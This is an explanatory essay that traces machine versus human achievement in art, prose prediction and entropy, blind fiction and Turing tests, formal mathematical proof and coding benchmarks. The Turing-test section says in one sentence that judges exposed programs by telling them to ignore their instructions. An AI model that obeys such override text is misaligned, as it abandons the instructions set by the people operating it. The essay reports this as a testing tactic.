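All these tests compare images, which leave out much of what is in a painting. Noll acknowledged that his photocopies removed the brushwork and size of Mondrian's canvas. Alexander's test included a scene from Alphonse Mucha's *Slav Epic*, a canvas about six metres by four, which his readers saw at screen size.

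A diffusion model produces a grid of colour values. A printer can put these on canvas, but they don't specify how thick the paint should be or which layer should show through another. In 2018 Christie's sold *Edmond de Belamy*, a print from an adversarial network, for $432,500, but the network had contributed only the image. In 1995, by contrast, AARON had controlled a machine that mixed dyes and applied them to paper. A blind test of physical paintings would have to include the choice and handling of materials, which is partly a robotics problem.

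### What still goes wrong

In 2024 the common faults in generated pictures were garbled text, misshapen hands and tangled bodies with limbs that emerged from nowhere. But the generator that OpenAI added to ChatGPT in 2025 could already write short text legibly. Measuring how often such faults still occur in late 2026 would require a random sample of ordinary output from current systems, not curated pictures from older ones.

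Artists' complaints in 2026 are more about meaning and style. In *The Art That Poses Back* (2026), contemporary artists scored ChatGPT's imitations of their works 4.83 out of 10. ChatGPT worked only from the images, without the ideas behind them, which are much of the work in conceptual art. One artist thought the results looked like work from the Munich Academy of Art in 1900. The artists knew a machine had made the imitations, so they probably scored them somewhat lower, as people usually do when work is labeled machine-made.

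Working painters have found uses for AI images they don't admire. *Where Does the Human End?* (2026) follows Chinese digital painters over five years. In 2022 one dismissed AI images as shallow and soulless, and a year later another admitted that many were hard to tell from human work. The painters came to use them for references, colour schemes, backgrounds and rough sketches. They still chose and corrected the final picture themselves, kept their signature style, and took responsibility for what they delivered.

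## Prose

One advantage of text over pictures and music as a test of machines is that anyone can cover the rest of a page, predict the next letter, and check the prediction against what the author wrote. Shannon turned this exercise into a measurement around the time he worked on chess and maze-solving, and today's language models train on much the same task.

### English by chance

In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, Shannon (1948) produced strings of letters that looked more and more like English. He started with 27 equally likely symbols (the letters and the space), which gave gibberish, and then accounted for how often each letter occurs and which letters follow which. He didn't need a computer. To imitate letter pairs, he copied a letter from a book, opened another page, read until that letter turned up, and copied the one after it. Using letter triples gave pronounceable non-words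 such as "grocid" and "pondenome".

Doing the same with whole words gave stretches like "the head and in frontal attack on an English writer". This method is a Markov chain, which Hiller and Isaacson later used for music, and it has the same weakness in both uses. Here, neighbouring words fit together, but the passage isn't about anything.

### Bits per character

A predictor gives every possible next character a probability. If the character that actually comes next had probability *p*, the prediction costs log₂(1/*p*) bits. A probability of one half costs one bit, a quarter costs two, and certainty costs nothing. Suppose a predictor has reached "the room was not ver" and the text continues "y li":

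| Next character | Probability it was given | Cost in bits |
|---|---|---|
| y | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| space | 0.95 | 0.07 |
| l | 0.05 | 4.32 |
| i | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The total is about 5.4 bits for four characters, or 1.35 bits per character. Most of it comes from the first letter of the new word, because many different words could come next. A predictor with no information gives each of the 27 symbols the same probability, which works out to 4.75 bits per character.

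Even a perfect predictor would have some loss, because writers are not fully predictable. The minimum average loss is the entropy of the text. Nobody can calculate it directly for English, but any predictor's average loss on a long sample gives an upper limit.

Shannon's *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951) estimated how well a person can predict English text. A reader guessed an unfamiliar passage letter by letter and learned the right answer after each guess. In one passage, 89 of 129 first guesses were correct. In the main experiment, the reader kept guessing each letter of text from a biography of Thomas Jefferson until it was right. With the previous 100 letters known, the first guess was right 80 times in 100. Shannon calculated an entropy between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character.

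The range is wide because the guesses show the reader's order of preference but not how sure the reader was. Suppose the first guess is right 80 percent of the time and the second guess is right the rest of the time. The reader may have faced an 80–20 choice at every letter, which gives an average of 0.72 bits per letter. Or the reader may have been certain of 60 percent of the letters and thought two possibilities equally likely for each of the others, which gives an average of only 0.4 bits per letter.

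Cover and King (1978), in *A Convergent Gambling Estimate of the Entropy of English*, addressed this by having people bet on the next letter at odds of 27 for 1. A bettor who puts a larger share of the money on the right letter wins more, so the probabilities can be estimated from the winnings. The estimate was 1.25 to 1.35 bits, according to *A New Look at the Classical Entropy of Written English* (2009), which also lists estimates of 1.46 from data compression and 1.77 from matching repeated strings.

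### Programs with hand-written rules

Most early text programs made no use of these statistics. In 1952 Christopher Strachey wrote a program for the Manchester University computer that composed love letters by filling fixed sentence patterns with words drawn at random from lists. It produced lines like "You are my avid fellow feeling." The sentences were grammatical because Strachey had written the patterns. But no sentence depended on the one before, so a letter could not develop a thought or refer to anything that had happened.

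In January 1954, IBM and Georgetown University demonstrated a program that translated more than 60 Russian sentences into English. It had a vocabulary of 250 words and six rules of grammar, and the organisers had chosen sentences that fitted them. The program could not handle ordinary Russian, in which new words and constructions appear constantly and the right translation of a word depends on the subject. In 1966 the US government's Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) reported that machine translation was slower and less accurate than human translation and cost twice as much. Most American funding for the field then ended.

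In 1966, Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT published ELIZA, a program that could imitate a psychotherapist. It looked for keywords in what the user typed, swapped the pronouns, and put the rest into a stock pattern. If a user typed that she was unhappy, it could ask how long she had been unhappy. Some users thought ELIZA understood them, although it had no information about the world and could not answer a simple factual question.

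### Back to prediction

IBM researchers later returned to Shannon's statistics with far more text. In *An Estimate of an Upper Bound for the Entropy of English*, Brown, Della Pietra and colleagues (1992) counted word triples in 583 million words and used the counts to predict each word from the two before it. On a separate sample of about six million characters, their model scored 1.75 bits per character. They thought people would probably do better, and admitted that word triples seemed "almost moronic" as linguistics. The model captured common phrases because it drew on so much text, but it missed meaning and most grammar.

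Neural networks do not need a table of phrases. Recurrent networks, such as LSTMs, process text in order and keep a fixed-size set of numbers that summarises what came before. Transformers, which replaced them, calculate how much weight to give each earlier piece of text within a window. Researchers often tested both on text8, a collection of Wikipedia text reduced to the 27-character alphabet that Shannon used.

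*Parallelizing Legendre Memory Unit Training* (2021) cites a score of 1.65 for a small LSTM, and *Dynamic Evaluation of Transformer Language Models* (2019) gives 1.27 for a larger one from 2016. The first deep transformer to do well on the test appeared in *Character-Level Language Modeling with Deeper Self-Attention* (2018), and *Augmenting Self-attention with Persistent Memory* (2019) lists the score of that model's successor, Transformer-XL.

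The more recent results come from large language models already trained on a great deal of text. *LLMZip* (Valmeekam, Narayanan and colleagues, 2023) tested Meta's LLaMA-7B, and *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (Zhong, Sivan and colleagues, 2026) tested a later and larger Meta model on 925 stories from Reddit.

| Predictor | Text | Bits per character |
|---|---|---|
| No knowledge | any, 27 characters | 4.75 |
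| Single-letter frequencies | English, 27 characters | 4.03 |
| Letter pairs | English, 27 characters | 3.32 |
| Letter triples | English, 27 characters | 3.1 |
| A person with 100 letters known, 1951 | a biography, 27 characters | 0.6–1.3 |
| Word triples, 1992 | mixed prose, 95 characters | 1.75 |
| Small LSTM, 2016 | text8, 27 characters | 1.65 |
| Larger LSTM, 2016 | text8, 27 characters | 1.27 |
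| Deep transformer, 2018 | text8, 27 characters | 1.13 |
| Transformer-XL, 2019 | text8, 27 characters | 1.08 |
| LLaMA-7B, 2023 | a book, 27 characters | 0.85 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, 2026 | Reddit stories, full text | about 0.9–1.2 |

The rows are only roughly comparable. The 1992 model also had to predict capitals, digits and punctuation. The text8 networks learned from 90 million characters, far less than LLaMA's training text. Zhong and colleagues measured 2.56 nats per token, or 3.7 bits, and the table uses their assumption of three to four characters per token. At four to five characters per token, the figure would be 0.7 to 0.9 bits per character. Genre also affects the results, since they found children's stories easier to predict than adult fiction, and poetry harder.

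Memorised text can also make a model look better than it is. LLaMA-7B scored 0.71 on text8, but its training text had apparently included Wikipedia. Valmeekam and colleagues therefore tested it on a book that Project Gutenberg had released only that month, which gave the 0.85 in the table. That score may still be slightly optimistic, because Gutenberg mostly reissues old books and the training text could have included another copy.

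Subject to those cautions, machines matched the score of human bettors in about 2016 and had probably passed it by 2019. A gain of 0.2 bits per character adds up to 20 bits over 100 characters, which means the better predictor gives the passage a probability about a million times higher.

Yet the networks of 2016 could not write a coherent page. The score barely reflects this because it is an average over characters, and spelling, grammar and common phrases settle most of them. Very few depend on details from earlier chapters. The 2018 transformer got no better when its window grew from 512 characters to 1,024. In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) found that recent models' predictions of web text were still improving with about 10,000 characters of context, or several pages. A model they trained themselves quickly learned to use nearby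 text, but learned to use distant text much more slowly.

### One token at a time

A language model generates text much as MusicGen generates music, by drawing one token at a time from its predicted probabilities and adding it to the end of the sequence. Its tokens are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed list, which has 32,000 entries for LLaMA-7B.

For example, the text so far might be "My first attempt at", and the candidates might be "reading" with a probability of 0.5, "writing" with 0.3 and "cooking" with 0.2. Operators can adjust these probabilities with a setting called temperature, *T*, which raises each one to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities to 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, which rescale to 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. Lower temperatures make the prose more predictable and repetitive, while higher ones make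 it more surprising and more often nonsensical.

A model trained only to predict text continues whatever it receives. If a user types a question, it may produce an answer, or it may produce five more questions, as in an exam paper. To change this, developers use instruction training, which begins by training the model further on requests with good responses. Then people compare pairs of its responses, and further training makes the kind they prefer more likely. In 2022 OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger.

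This training probably also contributes to the chatbot voice. The novelist Vauhini Vara has called ChatGPT's voice "polite, predictable, inoffensive, upbeat" and pointed out that great characters and plots are none of those things.

### The Turing test of 2025

Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran Turing's imitation game with 126 undergraduates and 158 people hired online. Each judge exchanged messages with a person and a program at the same time for up to five minutes. The analysis covered 1,023 games. The "persona" in the table is an instruction to play a shy young person who uses slang and knows internet culture.

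| Program | How often judges took it for the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% |
| LLaMA-3.1-405B with persona | 56% |
| LLaMA-3.1-405B without persona | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% |
| ELIZA | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% |

When GPT-4.5 used the persona, judges picked the real person only 27 percent of the time, far below the 70 percent Turing had forecast. They did worse than chance, as did the Bell Labs staff who compared Noll's picture with Mondrian's.

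The persona doubled GPT-4.5's score, which shows how much the result depends on style. The typical game had only eight messages, and most judges made small talk, which gave the program little chance to go wrong. Judges did best when they typed something bizarre or told the program to ignore its instructions, but few thought of it. Some judges were also easy to mislead, since ELIZA passed as human 23 percent of the time. One judge picked ELIZA because the real person had been so hostile. The test is good evidence that a model can pass for a human stranger in a short chat, but it doesn't show how long a model could fool a determined expert.

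### Poems and short fiction

In 2024 Brian Porter and Edouard Machery asked 1,634 people to tell poems by ten well-known poets from ChatGPT's imitations. They were right 46.6 percent of the time, slightly but clearly worse than guessing. The five poems that they least often took for human work were all by real poets. Most participants had little experience with poetry, and they may have mistaken difficulty for a machine's incoherence. Scheibner and colleagues found that real poetry is unusually hard for a model to predict, taking many more bits to encode than Wikipedia does. A program that favours likely words will tend to write easier poems than the poets it imitates.

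The most informative fiction test separated expert from lay readers. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) recruited 28 writers from leading American graduate programmes in creative writing. For $75 apiece, the writers wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 celebrated authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro got the same assignment, which included sample passages, a description of the author's style and a detailed summary of what should happen.

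The researchers then trained GPT-4o further on the complete works of 30 living authors, making a separate model for each. The same 28 writers and 516 college-educated lay readers compared human and machine passages without knowing which was which. No writer judged their own work.

| Machine passages chosen over human ones | Expert readers | Lay readers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary models, closer to the author's style | 29% | 51% |
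| Ordinary models, better written | 27% | 57% |
| Models trained on the author, closer to the style | 74% | 80% |
| Models trained on the author, better written | 58% | 70% |

The upper two rows are converted from the published odds ratios, which make the preferences look stronger than they were. Each ratio divides the odds of choosing the machine by the odds of choosing the person, which squares the odds. The experts' odds ratio of 0.13 for writing quality therefore means that they preferred the human passage by a little under three to one, not about eight to one.

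Experts and lay readers therefore disagreed about ordinary chatbots, but both preferred the specially trained models. Clichés explain a small part of the disagreement. Passages that a detection program could recognise as machine-made tended to have more clichés, and experts marked those passages down while lay readers did not. Lay readers also hardly agreed with one another, so their 57 percent is an average of very different tastes.

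The experts' 58 percent figure is less certain than their 74 percent figure because it rests on 270 judgements of 30 machine passages. The margin of error puts it between about 52 and 63 percent. The human writers were also imitating another author, which novelists don't usually do, and everyone was given the events of the scene. The experiment is strong evidence that a specially trained model can imitate an author's sentences, but it did not test whether a model can think of something worth writing about.

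A larger but less controlled comparison also favored machine prose. More than 86,000 readers compared human and machine passages in a New York Times quiz cited by Chakrabarty and colleagues, and 54 percent preferred the machine's.

### Detection and sameness

The detection program Pangram flagged 97 percent of the passages by ordinary models, 3 percent of those by models trained on one author, and none of those by humans. Pangram had apparently learned to recognise the usual chatbot style, which largely disappears when a model is trained to imitate a particular author.

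The program made no errors on 150 human passages, but it could still wrongly flag as many as 2 percent of human texts. If a publisher received 1,000 manuscripts, 100 of them machine-made in the ordinary way, the program would catch about 97 of those and might wrongly flag up to 18 of the 900 written by people.

A recognisable style is a problem when millions of people use the same few models. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite earlier research in which AI help made writers' stories more alike. Training models on individual authors avoids this shared style, but each of those 30 models copied a style that a person had already invented.

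### Whole books

In December 2022, Max Roser wrote for Our World in Data that AI systems could not yet produce long, coherent texts. Generating long texts has since become easy. *Llamazip* (2025), a study of text compression, used a model to generate a fairy-tale "novel" of 441,064 bytes, or roughly 75,000 words. The model wrote it in 160 steps, each new one prompted with the last 50 tokens of the step before. The study needed a long file and did not test whether the story made sense.

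Coherence over a long text is harder to show. Chakrabarty and colleagues thought that language models could not yet sustain plot, theme and quality over thousands of words without help, though they expected this to change. They tested models from 2024, and those of late 2026 are much stronger, so their remark may already be out of date. Even Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from 2024, has a context window of 128,000 tokens, about the length of a long novel. But a model that can fit a whole book in its window may still not use the first chapter properly when it writes the last.

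None of the blind tests described here used a text close to the length of a book. A 100,000-word novel is about 222 times as long as one of the 450-word passages, and a writer who can do each passage well may still fail to combine them into a coherent story. Roser's statement is out of date about length, but nobody has shown in a comparable test that a model can write a good novel unaided.

Books written by machines under human direction are already common. In 2023 Stephen Marche published a murder mystery, *Death of an Author*. He planned the story and directed the programs, and estimated that software had written 95 percent of the words. The same year, Amazon limited self-publishing authors to three new titles a day.

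Training a model on one author and generating 100,000 words cost a median of $81 in Chakrabarty's experiment, while the human writers would have charged about $25,000 for a manuscript of that length. The $81 covers only raw text, and somebody still has to plan, select and edit it. One fantasy author edited so carelessly that the published novel still contained an instruction to imitate another writer's style.

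## Mathematical proof

A mathematical proof is valid only if every step follows from the earlier ones. A computer can check those steps once somebody has written them out in full. Finding them is much harder, and for most of the time since 1948, people supplied the ideas while computers did the routine work.

### The Logic Theorist

In 1956, Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and the programmer Cliff Shaw completed the Logic Theorist, an early program that searched for proofs. It worked on theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell had tried to derive mathematics from logic. The program started with five axioms, statements it could assume without proof.

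It searched backwards from the theorem it had to prove. First it looked for an axiom or earlier theorem that would match the target once its letters were replaced. If it found none, it looked for a known statement of the form "A implies B" in which B matched the target, and then tried to prove A. To prove "A implies C", it could also take a known "A implies B" and try to prove "B implies C". Each new goal could lead to several others, so the search branched like the tree of moves in chess.

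One of its shortest proofs shows that if a statement *p* implies its own opposite, then *p* is false. The symbol ¬ means "not", ∨ means "or" and → means "implies".

| Formula | Reason |
|---|---|
| (A ∨ A) → A | axiom |
| (¬p ∨ ¬p) → ¬p | put ¬p in place of A |
| (p → ¬p) → ¬p | *Principia* defines A → B as ¬A ∨ B |

Newell's team gave the program the first 52 theorems of the book's second chapter, and it proved 38. About half of the proofs took less than a minute each, and a few took 15 to 45 minutes.

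These theorems are unusually easy for a computer, because it can settle each one by trying every combination of true and false. For example, "(*p* → ¬*p*) → ¬*p*" holds when *p* is true, because "*p* → ¬*p*" is then false and a false statement implies anything. It also holds when *p* is false, because ¬*p* is then true. In 1958 the logician Hao Wang wrote a program that used a similar systematic procedure and proved more than 200 of the book's theorems in under three minutes of computing time. The Logic Theorist's 38 out of 52 therefore reflects its search method more than the difficulty of the mathematics.

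### From checking cases to finding an argument

The four-colour theorem is the statement that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries have different colours. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken of the University of Illinois proved it in 1976 with about 1,200 hours of computer time.

In their proof of the four colour theorem, Appel and Haken assumed that some maps need five colours and considered one with the fewest countries. That map can't contain a country with only three neighbours. If it did, a mathematician could shrink that country away, colour the smaller map with four colours, then put the country back and give it a colour its neighbours don't use. Mathematicians call an arrangement they can rule out this way reducible. Every map has a country with at most five neighbours, but the case of five is hard. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof contained an error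 in that case, which nobody noticed for eleven years.

Appel and Haken listed nearly 2,000 larger arrangements and showed, mostly by hand, that every map must contain at least one of them. The computer then used a strategy supplied by people to check that each arrangement was reducible, which took more checking than any person could repeat.

In the Robbins conjecture the machine found the missing argument. Herbert Robbins had asked in the 1930s whether three equations are enough to produce all the laws of "and", "or" and "not". Two of them say that order and grouping don't matter. The third is

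¬(¬(x ∨ y) ∨ ¬(x ∨ ¬y)) = x.

This equation is plainly true in ordinary logic, but nobody could derive all the other laws from the three. The mathematician Steve Winker had shown that proving a simpler statement would be enough. In 1996 William McCune of Argonne National Laboratory gave the problem to EQP, a general program for proofs about equations. It proved Winker's statement in about eight days by combining known equations into new ones. Simon and Newell had expected a machine to prove an important new theorem by the late 1960s.

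### Proof checkers

Computer proofs were hard for referees to check. In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which states that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than a greengrocer's pile of oranges. After four years of work, twelve referees were only 99 percent sure the proof was correct, according to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es*. Hales then set out to have a computer check every step, in a project that ran from January 2003 to August 2014.

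Most such work now uses Lean, a programming language for proofs. Leonardo de Moura developed the first version in 2013 as a Microsoft project for proving software correct, as the blog Computational Complexity (2026) recounts. Mathematicians soon began to build a shared library of definitions and theorems for it, called Mathlib. In Lean, the theorem from the Logic Theorist's short proof looks like this:

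`theorem t (p : Prop) (h : p → ¬p) : ¬p := fun hp => h hp hp`

The part before `:=` states the theorem, and the rest proves it. Suppose *p* holds, and call that fact `hp`. The assumption `h` turns `hp` into a proof of ¬p, which contradicts `hp`, so *p* must be false. A large part of Lean expands shortcuts in the code, and a small part, the kernel, checks the expanded proof step by step. Lean has had bugs, but programmers have written kernels in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to be in another, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains.

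### Olympiad problems and FrontierMath

The International Mathematical Olympiad sets six problems for the best school pupils, who have nine hours over two days. In 2024 Google DeepMind's systems solved four and scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. People had translated the problems into the formal language Lean, and some solutions took up to three days. A year later, general language models from DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five problems in ordinary English within the contestants' time limit and scored 35 points, enough for a gold medal. The olympiad's graders marked DeepMind's answers, while OpenAI hired former medallists to mark its own. In the next Putnam competition, for North American undergraduates, a system called AxiomProver solved 8 of the 12 problems during the contest, according to a list of milestones from the developers of Lean.

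FrontierMath goes beyond school and university contests. Epoch AI, the research group behind the chess puzzles, launched the benchmark's hardest level, Tier 4, in July 2025 with 50 problems by professional mathematicians, each of which could take a specialist weeks. Each answer is a number or other definite object that is hard to guess, and a program checks only that answer, not the reasoning behind it.

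| Date | Best score on Tier 4 | Problem set |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | about 5% | original |
| May 2026 | 48% | original |
| September 2026 | 97.6% | corrected, 43 problems |

The last score belongs to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Epoch soon declared the tier saturated.

The figures are not strictly comparable. In June 2026 Epoch published a corrected set after finding errors in 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems, including the easier tiers. Correct answers are marked wrong when the answer key is wrong, so fixing the key can raise a score without any improvement in the system. Removing seven problems could have raised the May score from 48 to 56 percent at most, if the system had failed on all seven. Corrected answer keys could have raised it further. The systems also had different tools and amounts of computing time. These differences cannot explain the rise from 5 to 97.6 percent, but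 they make the gain since May less certain.

Another reason for caution is that OpenAI paid for the problems and has the questions and answers for most of them. Epoch kept 20 of the Tier 4 problems to itself to detect any unfair advantage. When it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro in January 2026, the model solved 10 of those 20 but only 5 of the 28 that OpenAI had. Cheating would have produced the opposite pattern, though the result is not evidence about later models.

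### What counts as evidence for a new result

Olympiad and FrontierMath problems already have known answers. A solution to an open problem can be judged only by its proof, so readers need to know who or what has checked that proof.

A checked final answer shows that a system got the right result, but its reasoning may have been faulty. A formally verified proof has no logical gaps, but a person still has to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended. When referees accept a proof, specialists have followed the argument, but they can miss a mistake, as Kempe's readers did. If outsiders can't check a company's claim, it is mainly evidence of what the company believes.

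In February 2026, OpenAI tried First Proof, a set of ten research-level problems. The company acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that the correctness of its attempts was hard to establish without expert review.

In May an unreleased OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős thought the maximum must grow more slowly than *n*^(1+δ) for every fixed δ above zero. The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, who had once tried and failed to disprove the conjecture, was impressed, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*.

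OpenAI followed in August with *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. The company said there had been no progress on the main result for each problem for at least a decade. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them.

### The Navier–Stokes claim

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for each of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, one of which is to determine whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time. Clay accepts either a proof that smooth flow always lasts or an example in which it breaks down, and the example may include a smooth outside force.

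On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced an example with such a force. The fluid starts at rest and forms a vortex that shrinks and speeds up without limit while its total energy stays finite. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that a group of about 10,000 copies of an unreleased model found the proof about 88 hours after the effort began. Work on the problem produced about 130 billion tokens of text, as much as a million long novels. GPT-6 Astra then translated the proof into Lean and verified it in 17 hours. Hales's team had needed more than eleven years for the Kepler proof, but they had much less formal mathematics to build on.

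The 88 hours do not include years of earlier human work. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed a way to combine infinitely many smooth flows into one that breaks down, but their method needed an outside force that was not smooth. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), OpenAI's proof relied heavily on their work. Charles Fefferman, who wrote Clay's description of the problem, called the two men the heroes of the story.

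OpenAI had started its work after hearing rumours about Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, who were using AI on related equations. Buckmaster questioned whether OpenAI had benefited from their unpublished work. OpenAI denied that its researchers or agents had seen it, but at first could not rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models.

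The result has held up so far. In October, however, a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the Lean code does not correspond to the 166-page paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution. If he is right, Lean has verified the theorem but not the argument in the paper, which mathematicians have been trying to read. Clay said on 11 September that the problem had "apparently been settled" and that it would take its time over the review.

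### 722 manuscripts

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, and within a day it withdrew three of them for errors, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the model had attempted roughly 4,000 problems. If each of the 372 corresponds to one problem attempted, OpenAI published manuscripts on about 9 percent of the problems. OpenAI chose both the problems and which results to publish, so this figure is not a success rate on a known test.

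About 42 percent of the main results came with Lean proofs. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the manuscripts to be right or fixable but thought some errors could be serious. He wanted OpenAI to also publish the problems its model had failed to solve. OpenAI said that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, Sutherland advises treating that claim as unverified until others can use the model.

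### Results since October

Later that month OpenAI claimed to have solved half of another Millennium problem by proving that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, is mathematically sound. The company withheld the 1,147-page written proof, and Peter Woit, a mathematician at Columbia University, complained in *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026) that the announcement did not even make clear what OpenAI had proved. On 10 November five physicists chosen by OpenAI confirmed that the Lean version stated the right problem, but they did not claim to fully understand the written proof, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*.

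On 20 November Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that the inputs at which a certain function equals zero all lie on one line, apart from a known set of exceptions. The positions of these points determine how far the count of prime numbers strays from its expected value. Computers had checked trillions of the points, but there are infinitely many, so checking cases could never prove the hypothesis as it had the theorem on map colouring.

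Alpöge published 17 million lines of Lean and a four-page note. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof after four checks. Specialists had already examined the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proved exactly that statement. Several proof checkers accepted the proof, two of which have been formally proved unable to accept a false proof.

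| Result | Evidence by late November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes with an outside force | Lean proof; Clay's review continues |
| OpenAI's 722 manuscripts | Lean proofs for about 42% of main results |
| Yang–Mills existence | Lean proof; five physicists checked the statement |
| Riemann hypothesis | Lean proof, certified by the Lean and Mathlib communities |
| Navier–Stokes without an outside force | a claim by Buckmaster and Alpöge |

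Nobody can fully check the last claim yet because its authors have not released a file of numerical data needed for one step, according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*. Clay awards a prize only after a solution has been in print for two years and mathematicians generally accept it. Clay's website still listed the Riemann hypothesis as unsolved on 22 November, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026).

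### How much of research is this?

Michael Douglas of Harvard thought the October manuscripts began a new era for mathematics. Many of his colleagues object that research also involves explaining why something is true. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), James Maynard of Oxford said that it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from the Navier–Stokes proof. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University thought the proof could still advance the field after serious rewriting.

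Even Alpöge admits that he has not mastered the mathematics around his Riemann proof. His work with Claude produced more than 250,000 pages, and he wrote that the model "far outpaced me near the finish line", according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). An explanation is still missing but may come, since Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has already posted a draft guide to the proof's methods.

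Machines are taking over some of the supporting work too. In November, Axiom Math announced that its agents had translated the Stacks Project, a reference work of some 7,654 pages, into about 16 million lines of Lean (Mehta, *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*). It is less clear who chooses the questions. Some of the problems in the October manuscripts were so specialised that several mathematicians suspect OpenAI's model posed them itself. OpenAI did not answer a question about this.

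Mathematicians also develop an area for years before anyone solves its main problem, and the new systems could discourage them from doing this work in public. After the Navier–Stokes announcement, Terence Tao warned (quoted in Willison, 2026) that even a rumour can now set off a huge AI effort on someone else's problem, which gives researchers a reason to keep promising ideas to themselves.

Edward Witten, who helped write Clay's statement of the Yang–Mills problem, points out that OpenAI's proof built on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. He knows of no comparable groundwork for the other half of the problem and guesses, "at the risk of possibly sounding foolish", that a solution is pretty far off.

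## Writing software and finishing long tasks

A proof in Lean is a computer program, and the proof checker determines whether it is correct. Ordinary programs are harder to judge, because passing test cases doesn't show that a program will work for every user or that colleagues will be able to change it later. Even so, machines have done part of the work of programming since the early 1950s.

### Automatic programming

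The first programmers wrote every machine instruction themselves and kept track of where each number was stored in memory. "Automatic programming" meant giving some of this work to the computer. In 1952 Grace Hopper had a UNIVAC computer assemble programs from a library of ready-made pieces, and Alick Glennie wrote a simple translator for the Manchester machine. Fortran, which John Backus's team at IBM released in 1957, won over most scientific programmers.

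Fortran let people write something close to algebra. A compiler, a program that translates such statements into machine instructions, turned `X = A + B*C` into four instructions: load B, multiply by C, add A, and store the result as X. Statements that repeated a calculation over a whole table saved much more writing.

*The FORTRAN Automatic Coding System* (Backus et al., 1957) describes a programmer who took a one-day course and then wrote a job in four hours, using 47 statements. The computer translated them into about 1,000 instructions in six minutes. He guessed that coding the job by hand would have taken three days. Fortran cut the number of lines he had to write to about a twenty-first, but his time only to a sixth, assuming eight-hour days. He still had to work out what to write, and then find a mistake in it.

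Programmers kept their jobs after compilers arrived because demand for software grew much faster than each programmer's output. Fred Brooks, who had managed development of a large IBM operating system, argued in *No Silver Bullet* (1986) that most of the remaining difficulty lay in deciding exactly what a program should do. Removing all the other work would raise productivity tenfold only if it took up nine-tenths of the time.

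### Repairing real programs

Language models can write code from a description in ordinary English. SWE-bench, released by a Princeton-led team in 2023, tests this with 2,294 problems from 12 open-source projects. The model receives a project's code and a report of a fault or missing feature, and has to change the code. Tests hidden from the model then check whether the change works. The best model in the original experiments, Claude 2, solved 1.96 percent of the problems.

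In 2024 OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 problems that programmers had screened for fairness. The top score passed 80 percent in late 2025, and Anthropic reported almost 94 percent for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The easier subset accounts for some, but not most, of the rise since 2023.

OpenAI had stopped relying on the Verified set by then. In February 2026 it published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4 percent of them had tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16 percent of the set. If those tests rejected every solution but the original one, a model that produced its own correct fixes could score no more than about 84 percent. A model could score higher by reproducing original fixes from its training data, and OpenAI found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems.

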